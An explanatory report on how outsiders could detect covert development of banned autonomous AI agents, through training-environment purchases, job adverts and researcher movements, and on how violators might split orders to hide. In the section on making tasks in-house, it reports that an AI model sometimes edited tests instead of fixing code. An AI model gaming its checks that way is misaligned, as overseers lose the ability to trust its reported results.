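# How covert development of autonomous AI agents could be discovered from outside

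## What would a covert agent program be, and what could give it away?

An AI tool answers a question or performs a bounded task when a person asks. An AI agent plans and acts over many steps toward a goal with little human direction. A chatbot that drafts a letter is a tool, while a system that is told to "find us a cheaper office" and spends a week searching listings, writing to landlords and booking viewings is an agent. Some researchers and legislators want to allow tools but ban, license or postpone agents, or to halt the most advanced AI of either kind. A covert program is agent development that such a rule bans or requires the developer to declare, and that the developer hides from those who check compliance.

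The line between autonomous agents and other AI systems is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes a spectrum from passive systems, which supply information and leave the user to act, to autonomous agents, which act with little outside input or oversight. A rule has to draw a line somewhere on this spectrum, and where it draws the line determines what a violator must hide.

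### What the proposals forbid

The most direct approach is to cap agency itself. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that regulators measure the agency of systems built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and set a maximum, much as they set emission standards. Development or deployment would have to stop if a system exceeded that maximum. Cohen and colleagues, quoted in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), would intervene earlier. They argue that no developer should be allowed to build a sufficiently capable "long-term planning agent", and that the resources for building one should be stringently controlled. The Profile itself only advises developers to take great caution.

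Aguirre's scheme rates a system on three traits: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer must register a system that is strong in two of them before training it. If the system is strong in all three, a national authority must first approve a safety and security plan. The scheme also caps computation at 10²⁷ FLOP for training (a FLOP is one arithmetic step on a computer) and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running the system, and forbids everything above the cap until governments agree to lift it. His test for strong autonomy covers systems that perform many-step tasks without significant oversight. It also covers systems that someone could easily alter to do so, which matters a great deal for detection.

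A halt would limit the scale of AI training and hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The paper's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, is about 4 × 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. The treaty also restricts research that would make AI more capable, but people could keep using existing AI.

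A milder version of the halt has reached the US Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced companion bills in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. It would also pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has written its rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning an advanced system during the pause, and it defines such a system as one whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. Neither bill has left committee. Sanders plans to revive the legislation when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an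 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

So a violator of the treaty has to hide a large amount of computing, whatever its purpose, while a violator of an agency ceiling can run a large data center openly and has to hide only the tasks the model is trained on.

### How a language model becomes an agent

Making an agent takes mostly the same work as making a chatbot. The first step is pretraining. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the developer repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting text and images from an enormous collection. Aguirre put the computation for the leading models of early 2025 at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). He also equates a cluster of about 1,000 H100 chips with 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Such a cluster would need about four months of uninterrupted work at full speed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP,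 and eight chips would need about forty years.

The second step is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the model's weights toward the attempts that scored well. Training an agent requires tasks with many steps. These usually take place in an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace such as a copy of a website or a code repository. The model writes a command, the environment runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task ends and an automatic check scores the attempt. After a very large number of attempts, the model tends to choose sequences of actions that complete the task.

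Third, the developer needs software that lets the model act. Aguirre divides it into tooling (a web browser, a document editor, a way to run programs) and scaffolding, which connects a model's outputs to another model's inputs or back to its own. The developer may then retrain the model to use this software better. Last, somebody has to try the agent on real work.

| Step | Outside purchases | People | Chips | Contact with the internet |
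|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Chips or cloud time; data | Specialists in large training runs | Thousands, for months | Bulk collection of web pages, possibly years earlier |
| Practice on scored tasks | RL environments, unless staff build them | Engineers who write tasks and scoring rules | Many, both to run the attempts and to adjust the weights | None, if the environments are copies |
| Tooling and scaffolding | Little | A few programmers | Few | None while they write it |
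| Trials and use | Accounts, subscriptions, payments | Testers | More with every agent that runs at once | Yes, if the agent works on live websites |

Pretraining has the biggest footprint, but it is the same for a tool and an agent. Scaffolding is the step that most plainly turns a tool into an agent, but it needs only a few programmers and leaves almost nothing to see. Only practice and live trials could therefore leave traces that are both visible and specific to agents, and even practice is ambiguous. Developers also use long chains of reasoning to retrain systems that only answer questions, as Aguirre describes for DeepSeek-R1, and a lawful coding assistant has good reason to practice in code repositories.

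Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests two ways around this: "myopic" models with limited planning ability, and pure "oracles" that avoid answering questions about what to do. If lawful tools had to take one of those forms, a developer who wanted an agent would have to redo more of the training and would leave more traces. Otherwise, a covert program can be as small as those in the last two rows of the table and can start from a product the developer has already declared.

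### Who would be hiding

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three violators. The first is a state with secret sites. It is very good at security and may own data centers unknown to inspectors, who may not know that the project exists either. It can also do in-house much of what a company would buy, which removes many of the purchases in the table. Scher regards the secret data center as the hardest problem, although he says that chips and the buildings that house them are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

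A known company that hides one line of work presents nearly the opposite problem, because inspectors already know where it is. Scher describes such firms as highly competent and generally law-abiding, and under his treaty they could go on serving existing models to customers. They therefore have a lawful explanation for all their chips, engineers and electricity, so an outside observer learns very little from measuring how much of each they have. Information about the content of the hidden team's work, such as its code, its training tasks or what its members say, would expose it.

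A covert program could also be a small group, perhaps academics with an ideological motive. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations that went into two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. The treaty lets anyone keep twice that much hardware unmonitored, so the group's hardware would be legal and only its research would break the rule. But he adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and checking them takes computing that is easier to spot. He expects such groups to advance slowly, or through some new paradigm, if they advance at all.

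That expectation concerns the frontier of AI. A rule against agents is easier to break than a rule against frontier research, because anyone can download the weights of some capable models, such as DeepSeek-R1. A group that does so skips the forty years and starts at the second row of the table.

All three hiders may come to need fewer people. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of AI research within several years, and he argues that a violator would then need only computing power. Signals that depend on hiring or on colleagues talking would weaken.

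### Why a trace may not show a purpose

A signal is anything observable from outside that is more likely if a covert program exists than if it does not. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that a country can use to look for such signals without the suspect's consent: satellite and infrared images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. For example, an analyst who knows how much electricity reaches a building can roughly estimate how many operations its chips perform.

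Apart from the whistleblower, though, these methods mainly reveal where AI work happens and how large it is. Most inputs to agents are also inputs to lawful tools, so a signal may show that AI work exists without showing its purpose. How much this matters depends on the rule. Under the treaty, a cluster of 1,000 chips outside a monitored site is itself a violation, whatever its purpose. Under a rule that permits tools, the same cluster is informative only when compared with declared work, meaning the computing, research and products that its owner has reported to inspectors.

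How much suspicion a signal justifies depends on two numbers, the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is how common the hidden thing is among those being watched, before anyone has seen a signal. For AI, it is how common covert programs are among the developers or states being watched. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the hidden thing exists than if it does not. Suppose a landlord allows cats but forbids dogs, and tenants in two of the 100 flats secretly keep a dog, so the base rate is 2 percent. In a given month, 90 percent of the flats with a dog receive a parcel from a pet shop, and so do 30 percent of the others, because of the cats. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or three. About 31 flats get a parcel and fewer than two of them have a dog, so a parcel raises the probability that a given flat has a dog from 2 percent to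 about 6 percent.

Barking is better evidence. If neighbours hear it from 60 percent of the flats with a dog and, because of televisions, from 1 percent of the others, barking is 60 times as likely to be heard from a flat with a dog. A flat where they hear it is then slightly more likely than not to have one. But in a city of 100,000 flats with twenty hidden dogs, the same rates would mean barking from twelve flats with a dog and about a thousand without one.

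If a rule bans autonomous agents but permits AI tools, high electricity use is weak evidence of a covert agent program, because permitted work uses electricity too. Small groups are hard to detect because very many people own a handful of chips and almost none of them are breaking the rule, so even a strong signal would mostly flag innocent people. Monitoring a few dozen known companies would produce fewer false alarms because there are far fewer candidates to check. Nobody has measured a base rate for covert agent programs, since no rule yet exists to break. The closest published figure is Scher's informal guess that a criminal ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. He calls the figure speculative, and it estimates effort, not the number of secret programs. Analysts can do better by combining several signals, provided that the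 signals do not all reflect the same underlying fact.

The signals would appear roughly in the order a program develops. Purchases of training tasks and RL environments, which are sold commercially, would come early. Recruitment produces job adverts, and outsiders can notice when researchers change employers or stop publishing. Chips, electricity and cloud contracts can exceed what the declared work requires. A released product may handle long tasks better than its maker's declared training can explain. Agents being tested visit websites, open accounts and pay for services, and the companies that run those sites and services keep logs. At any stage, employees, contractors or local residents may report what they have seen.

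## Would buying training tasks and environments reveal an agent program?

A developer that wants a model to handle a company's travel expenses needs tasks, graders and an RL environment, in this case a copy of a commercial expense system with invented employees, receipts and spending limits. A task is an instruction, such as "file Maria's seven receipts from Lisbon and send anything over the hotel limit to her manager". The grader is usually a short program that checks the copy's database once the model has stopped. The attempt passes if the database contains seven claims with the right amounts, one of them waiting for the manager, and nobody else's records have changed. For work with no single right answer, such as a slide deck, a second language model can mark the result against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

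Developers buy training tasks and environments, often as one package. Barber and Denain studied this trade for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026, using answers from 18 people at environment startups, leading laboratories and younger model developers. They report that one copy of an office application may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one, because a code repository costs little to set up.

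Developers also have to keep replacing tasks, because a model learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted at least 2 or 3 percent of attempts to succeed, and a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. In *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026), Jerry Wu, who runs the environment company Halluminate, estimates that the complexity of its products has to double roughly every six to eight months to keep them useful. An agent program that relied on sellers would therefore probably place a series of orders, and the difficulty of the latest one would suggest what the buyer's model can already do. For example, a buyer of two-day tasks probably has a model that completes a few of them.

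Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies that sell environments. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. Larger data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing also sell environments, and their main asset is a supply of experts. Software engineers build the copy. Finance professionals, doctors or lawyers, on contracts of at least three months, design the tasks, write the expected solutions and set the scoring rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, describes a startup that pays professionals in fields such as accounting and customer support to rebuild their own jobs as simulations.

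### What an order costs

Most of the prices below come from people Barber and Denain interviewed. The website price comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm Kourabi and Patel write for.

| What the developer buys | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 (one interviewee) |
| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 |
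| A quarter's contract | Often six or seven figures |
| Sole use of the goods | Four to five times the shared price |

A developer that needs 10,000 tasks would pay between $2 million and $20 million for them, at $200 to $2,000 each. If each copied application supports 200 tasks, the developer also needs 50 copies, which cost $1 million if all are plain websites and $15 million if all are faithful replicas. Mechanize, a company that sells coding environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing per task during RL, which comes to $24 million for the whole set. The total is between $27 million and $59 million, of which $3 million to $35 million goes to sellers. A secretive buyer might want exclusive use, which would multiply the amount paid to sellers by four or five.

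A 10,000-task order would not be remarkable for a leading laboratory, even one spending at the low end of what has been reported for Anthropic. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year and that this would probably grow three- to fivefold into 2026.

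Sellers' revenues have grown quickly since then. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's account of a financial document from Mercor. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent of it came from foundation model developers. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, puts Handshake above $1 billion and Micro1, a younger rival, at $500 million.

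Those revenues cover every kind of training data and expert labor, and there seems to be no reliable total for environments alone. The best clue to their share is a statement by Scale AI, another data company, that nearly half of its new data-training projects involve RL environments. Estimates of the whole market differ widely. Micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, told Wired that buyers spend $40 billion to $50 billion a year on data, a figure that Wired could not verify, according to Infobae's *Empresas de IA ofrecen hasta USD 2 millones por los correos* (2026). The research firm Gartner expects spending on AI data to grow from under $1 billion in 2025 to almost $6.5 billion in 2027, Inc. Russia reports. Gartner is presumably counting something narrower, because Surge alone reported $1.2 billion in revenue for 2024, according to *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents*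 (Çelebi, 2025). Nobody would find a $20 million order by watching market totals, since it is 1 percent of what Mercor alone earns in a year at its June rate.

### Lawful buyers

Buying environments is poor evidence of wrongdoing today because most buyers are training agents openly and no rule forbids it. The range of buyers is also growing. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes that big technology companies, developers of open models, application companies and the Fortune 500 are adopting the services that Mercor built for the leading laboratories. He has an interest in saying so, but in its financial plans Mercor also expects AI startups and large corporations to bring in more revenue than foundation-model developers by 2028.

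A large order for training tasks would be stronger evidence of a covert agent program if a ban on agents left lawful organizations with less reason to place one. As an invented example, suppose that 200 organizations could place a large order for office tasks, that two of them run covert agent programs, and that 80 percent of covert programs place such an order. If 40 percent of the lawful organizations do so too, the likelihood ratio is two, and an order raises the probability of a covert program from 1 percent to about 2 percent. If a ban cuts the lawful share to 5 percent, the ratio becomes 16 and the probability rises to about 14 percent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on what lawful developers would still have reason to buy.

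A developer allowed to build only tools would still have some reason to buy tasks and environments. It needs to test whether its model has become too autonomous, and the natural way is to put the model in an environment and see how far it gets. But testing takes far fewer tasks than training. Halluminate's test of company-acquisition work had 88 tasks, and OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, has a little over 1,000. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks. One employee of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for testing by 10 or 20 to one. An order for 10,000 tasks would therefore be hard to explain as testing.

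Supervised fine-tuning is a weaker excuse for these purchases. In this method, the developer trains the model on recordings of successful attempts, without having it make many new attempts and scoring them. A founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the frontier often prefer this method because large-scale RL is difficult to run. But a model that learns from recordings of long sequences of actions is still being trained as an agent. The excuse works only if the recordings are short, such as those of a model looking up one fact before it answers.

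A developer buys a website copy once and reuses it for later models, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A company that bought environments while agents were legal could keep training in them after a ban. It would need harder tasks as its model improved, but its staff could write some of those inside copies it already owned. The purchases worth examining may therefore predate the ban by years.

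### Who holds the records

The seller knows the most about a purchase, because it has the contract, the invoices and the delivered tasks, and often some idea of what the customer's model gets wrong. These companies are small, so an inspector could cover much of the outsourced trade by checking a few dozen sets of books. Halluminate has nine employees, and Wu says that four of the top five American laboratories with closed models are paying customers.

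The seller does not know how the customer uses the goods. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers used environments for recordings and how much for RL, the founder replied that this "would be pretty hard to answer". A seller's records could show that a company bought 5,000 long office tasks, but not whether it trained on them.

Sales to China partly test how well outsiders can trace such purchases. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identified at least nine American companies that help Chinese laboratories with training data, some of it in the form of environments. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026), a partisan outlet's summary of an advocacy group's report, relays Forbes's finding that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend roughly $500 million a year with American data companies, and that AfterQuery alone earns at least $50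 million from them. Reporters without legal powers could therefore identify sellers and customers and estimate the value of the trade. These sales were apparently legal, however, so the sellers had only commercial reasons to be discreet. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* also points out that the $500 million covers a broader category of data and that the reports give no separate figure for environments, which an inspector would want.

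Even the share of Mercor's revenue that comes from Chinese customers is disputed. It was about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Forbes figures. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that Foody confirmed the Chinese business and put it below 1 percent. The two claims may refer to different periods, but one percentage point of $2 billion a year is $20 million, enough to pay for all 10,000 tasks in the example above at the top price.

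Contractors know what the work involves but often don't know who the client is. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor doesn't tell its experts whose AI they are training. An accountant could testify that she spent three months writing week-long, multi-step bookkeeping tasks, but someone else would have to link her work to the buyer. A server may already hold records of that link. In a lawsuit that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre summarizes, plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitors its contractors' computers and shares the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

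Banks and payment firms hold less detailed records, which show who paid whom, when and how much. An agency with financial intelligence powers could use them to find an undeclared subsidiary that pays an environment company every quarter. The records would not show whether the money bought spreadsheet tasks or mathematics problems.

The owner of the copied software is a less promising source of evidence. Builders have to study the original, and automated collection of its pages can show up in the owner's logs. Google has tightened its limits on such collection from products like Gmail, which makes copying harder. But builders who redraw the screens by hand may need little more than an ordinary user account. Sometimes the owner is a partner and already knows about the copying. Barber and Denain list several partnerships between laboratories and software companies, including Anthropic's with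 Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and think it likely that the partners often help create environments or tasks.

Companies that sell their internal data are a newer group of witnesses. Micro1 says it will spend $1 billion within a year on such data, paying $100,000 to $2 million for a mid-sized company's, and resell it to model developers. The head of one recruitment firm has talked openly about selling Micro1 his firm's Slack messages and customer records. Spirit Airlines, which is bankrupt, put 80,000 email accounts and 500 million internal messages up for sale. According to Infobae, Google bid $10 million, Micro1 bid $2.5 million more, and the flight attendants' union objected in court. The sale is on hold. Few purchases of training material leave such a complete record, and the bidders, prices and contents became public in this case because a bankruptcy court and an angry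 union were involved.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used free software library, and the infected versions stayed online for about forty minutes. Mercor, whose customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, later confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Fortune, 2026). Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite* reports that a hacking group, Lapsus$, claimed the attack and offered to sell 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews. The coverage also revealed a confidential project, code-named "Chordus", in which contractors taught Meta's models to check their answers against several web sources.

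The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. Meta's pause was still in force in July. These reactions suggest that the companies thought the leaked material would reveal something. Clubic reports that laboratories feared losing labeling protocols, data-selection criteria and training strategies more than losing personal data.

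The episode suggests that purchases of training tasks and environments could reveal an agent program, but the evidence is incomplete. One supplier held material on the training projects of several direct competitors, so a lawful inspection of that supplier could have covered all of them at once. The claims that customers' datasets and secret projects leaked were still unconfirmed when Fortune reported them, and nobody has shown publicly that the stolen files would let a reader match each project to its client and purpose. Inspectors also can't rely on thefts to obtain such files.

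### Getting the tasks without buying them

None of these records would reveal a developer that makes its own tasks, and more developers are doing so. A founder told Barber and Denain of "substantially more in-housing". Developers do this partly to avoid the seller's margin and partly to keep their training priorities confidential, which a covert program would also want. OpenAI is building its own team of human experts, and xAI has recruited such people since it started, though this hiring shows up in job adverts. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Maps, so it has no need to copy them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' activity into training tasks. The companies whose lawful business could best hide a covert program are therefore also the ones that could most easily do without sellers.

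Small groups can use free collections of training environments. Prime Intellect, a company that also sells computing power, runs an open hub of environments aimed at smaller developers. A group that downloads an open model and trains it on these environments pays for neither, although it still needs computing power.

Software can now produce many of the tasks too, at least for programming. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection, was built from about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) in 30,000 public repositories. The pipeline selects those that fix a described problem and come with tests. A language model then works out how to install each program, and the pipeline runs the tests before and after the fix. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails beforehand, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and nothing else breaks. That left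 21,336 tasks, or about one for every twenty pull requests. SWE-smith instead starts with working software and inserts bugs, some written by a language model and some made by mechanical changes such as deleting a loop. It keeps every bug that breaks at least one existing test.

DeepSeek's 24,667 tasks also came from GitHub, the largest public host of code. Buying them at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. Using public code avoids that expense, but training on the tasks would still take about $59 million of computing at Mechanize's figure of $2,400 a task. The evidence of such a program would therefore be in the data center rather than in sellers' records.

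Programming is a favorable case because working software often comes with tests that serve as graders. Expense systems and hospital records offices have no equivalent. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that people let an AI write the site and barely check it. A bad environment can be worse than none, because models find loopholes that let them score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing the program. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking, which is a large part of what sellers charge for. Human experts still write most rubrics, although Kourabi and Patel expect models to get better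 at it.

Purchases are likely to remain a useful signal longest for office and professional work, and they are already a weak signal for coding. A lack of orders would be very weak evidence that a large software company had no agent program. It would be slightly stronger evidence for a developer with no software products, few engineers and a model that was suddenly good at accounting, but the model's new skill would then itself be evidence of a program.

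### The most telling purchases

If a rule allowed tools and banned agents, the content of an order would matter much more than its price. The weights in this table are untested judgments.

| Order | Lawful reason to place it | Weight as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems or short coding exercises | Training a model that answers questions | Almost none |
| A few hundred tasks in copied applications | Testing a model for excessive autonomy | Low |
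| Thousands of short tasks in one copied application | Building a bounded assistant for that application | Moderate |
| Thousands of long tasks that run across several applications | Hard to think of one | High |
| A frozen copy of a whole company, with tasks | A search tool could use the documents but would not need the tasks | High |

The length of the purchased tasks matters because tools perform bounded tasks. One of Halluminate's test tasks asks the model to mark up a contract using a store of 160 files, 21 emails in nine threads and notes from four meetings. The terms of the deal change along the way, and the model has to find the latest instructions and leave the rest of the contract alone. A company building a tool that answers questions about contracts would have little use for thousands of such tasks. Variety also matters, because a maker of accounting software has an obvious motive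 to buy accounting tasks, but not tasks that move between a chat program, a browser, a code editor and a customer database.

The extreme case is the frozen company, one of Micro1's three schemes. Micro1 takes a firm's data up to a certain date and sells it as a simulated workplace, where a model learns to work in an existing context. It usually tries to license all the firm's data, so that a model can reproduce an employee's work. Such an order would be hard to explain to an inspector who had been told that the buyer makes a question-answering service.

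A careful buyer would split that order. Kourabi and Patel note that a developer can combine separate copies of Slack, a browser and a code editor into one realistic task. A covert program could buy each copy from a different seller, with a modest number of short tasks, and have its own staff write the long tasks that combine the copies. Each seller would see an ordinary customer. Only someone who could compare several sellers' records, and who knew which companies had the same owner, would see what the buyer was assembling.

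## What do job adverts, researchers' movements and publications reveal?

A covert program that writes its own training tasks needs people who can write them, and companies usually find such people by advertising. These adverts can be frank. In its advert for a *Research Engineer, Universes*, Anthropic explains that the team trains models to perform long, difficult tasks in highly realistic settings. The models practice coping with interruptions, keeping track of a long exchange and using judgment when the goal is open-ended. The pay is $500,000 to $850,000 a year. An outsider can learn from this that Anthropic trains agents, what it wants them to learn and roughly how much it values the work, but not how many people are on the team or how well the training is going.

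In its job advert *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra*, OpenAI writes that one team does the reinforcement learning for all the agentic models in its products, "from o1 to 5.5". It adds that the training ends in one large run, and that the team decides which improvements go into it, such as memory or the ability of several agents to work together. If OpenAI later told an inspector that one of those models was only a question-answering tool, the inspector could cite the advert as evidence against that claim.

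Companies disclose this much in their job adverts because specialists won't apply for a job they can't recognize. A covert program could write a vaguer advert, but an ordinary-sounding software job at $850,000 a year would attract attention, so the program would do better to approach people privately.

### Reading adverts in bulk

For Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) collected and read the descriptions of open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Fifteen of the roles concerned a consumer device at OpenAI. One was for an engineer to build imaging systems for something portable and battery-powered, another was for a researcher to run AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned a custom chip. Denain and Hutcheson concluded that OpenAI was probably building a portable device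 with a camera and its own AI chip. An analyst looking for a covert program would work the same way, since adverts that look harmless individually could look suspicious together.

They also found an Anthropic team that builds RL environments and manages the companies that sell them. An inspector would then know whom to ask about Anthropic's purchases.

Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) studied adverts from DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and three other Chinese developers in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. DeepSeek advertised for an "Agent Harness R&D Engineer" (a harness is the software that lets a model act) and for someone to help run a data center in Inner Mongolia. But the adverts did not show how much computing power any company had, or whether it rented chips abroad.

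Neither study gives an error rate, and nobody seems to have counted how many such inferences were right. The closest thing to a check is a comparison with financial reports. Most of the commercial jobs at Z.ai involved selling to businesses, and 73.7 percent of its 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own equipment. MiniMax mostly wanted marketing staff, and it earned about 70 percent of its revenue from consumer products. The adverts matched the accounts, but the comparison was not blind, and neither company was trying to hide how it makes money. Denain and Hutcheson add that one advert may lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings may be large or may not exist yet.

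Government tenders could be similarly revealing. A ministry that publicly asked for simulated offices with scored tasks would disclose about as much as Anthropic does. But a state can classify its tenders or give the work to a contractor it already employs, so the lack of a public tender would be very weak evidence that it had no program.

### Nearly everyone is hiring for agents

Five of the six Chinese companies were advertising jobs in coding or coding agents when Wu and colleagues looked. OpenAI and Anthropic were too, and their suppliers also advertise such jobs. Fleet AI, which builds tests and environments for AI laboratories, wants engineers to help build models that reliably carry out long, multi-step tasks.

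If five in six lawful developers place such job adverts, a covert program can be at most 1.2 times as likely to place them, even if every covert program does. Seeing an advert would then raise a 2 percent suspicion that a developer is running a covert program to at most about 2.4 percent.

If agents were banned, a job advert for work on them would be stronger evidence, as would an order for training tasks, but only a careless violator would still advertise. Adverts from before the ban may be more useful, because they name the teams that trained agents and describe each team's work. An inspector who had kept copies could ask what the members of the Universes team were doing now.

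### How many people there are to watch

This kind of follow-up is practical only if there are few enough people to follow. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty to halt advanced AI, give several counts, depending on who is included.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Researchers critical to progress at the frontier | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
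| Employees of the relevant hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

Scher, writing alone, treats tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. A member of the team that drafted the treaty has guessed that if the top 500 researchers stopped working at the frontier, algorithmic progress would slow to perhaps 33 percent of its current rate. They called this an uncertain gut estimate and gave no data. Even if the guess is right, progress would continue at a third of the old rate, so watching 500 people would not be enough to stop a patient violator.

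These counts also cover the wrong people for a rule that allows tools and bans agents. They cover people who can advance the frontier, but a group that starts from a downloadable model mainly needs people who can repeat known methods. The number of people who can do that is probably closer to the number of conference attendees than to the critical few, and it may exceed the number of attendees.

It is also hard to tell who belongs to the pool. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) estimates the number of machine-learning researchers at consulting firms. For Publicis Sapient, which has about 21,000 employees, six separate estimates range from 2 to 356, and the study's final figure is 6, with a range of 2 to 19. For Abacus.AI, which has 185 employees, the separate estimates range only from 3 to 25. A few specialists are much harder to count from outside in a very large company, which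 is also where a small covert team could most easily hide.

Chinese hiring habits make a watch list even less complete. In their job adverts, the Chinese companies required an average minimum of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 years at the American laboratories, and nearly a fifth of the Chinese engineering jobs were for students and recent graduates. An agency that built its list from the names on published papers and the staff of known laboratories would miss somebody who went straight from university into a covert program.

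### Departures and gaps

Researchers who join a secret project may leave a job without naming the next one, stop appearing at conferences or move somewhere unexpected. There seems to be no public case in which such traces exposed a covert AI program, so analysts have to estimate their value.

As an invented example, suppose 10 percent of the 5,000 technical staff leave their employers each year, and one in ten of those who leave does not disclose a new employer. This would give 50 unexplained departures a year, few enough for an agency to look into each one. The same rates among 70,000 conference attendees would give 700.

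Clusters of unexplained departures should be more informative. At those rates a team of 50 would average one unexplained departure every two years, and five in a single year would almost never happen if people left independently. But colleagues often leave together. The founders of a start-up, for example, may take several colleagues with them and keep the company's purpose quiet until it has a product. A cluster therefore probably means that a secretive venture exists, but most such ventures would be lawful.

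Location could help separate them. About 85 percent of the jobs advertised by the leading American laboratories are in San Francisco, and of the Chinese adverts that give a location, 93 percent list Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. Several senior researchers moving to a remote province would stand out, although some staff have lawful reasons to go to one, such as working at the data center in Inner Mongolia.

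International moves by researchers are too common to mean much. According to a survey of 21 conferences reported in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), 22,400 people published at the leading machine-learning conferences in 2018, and about a third of them worked in a different country from where they earned their doctorates. Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* mentions an AI chip researcher who trained at Oxford and then joined Nanjing University, so both his origin and his destination are public. Moves deserve attention when the researcher's destination can't be found.

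Some covert programs would cause no visible movement of researchers. A company can move engineers from a declared team to a hidden one without changing their job titles, and a state can keep a professor on the university's payroll while they work on the program. Researchers' movements are therefore mainly evidence of programs that need a new organization or site.

### China's travel limits

The best-documented change in researchers' movements is China's tightening control over their travel. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some engineers also had to report foreign travel plans, though they did not always need approval. By May 2026 the government required certain founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba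 and DeepSeek, to get permission before going abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which carries Bloomberg's report, cites anonymous sources who said officials choose people by their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer.

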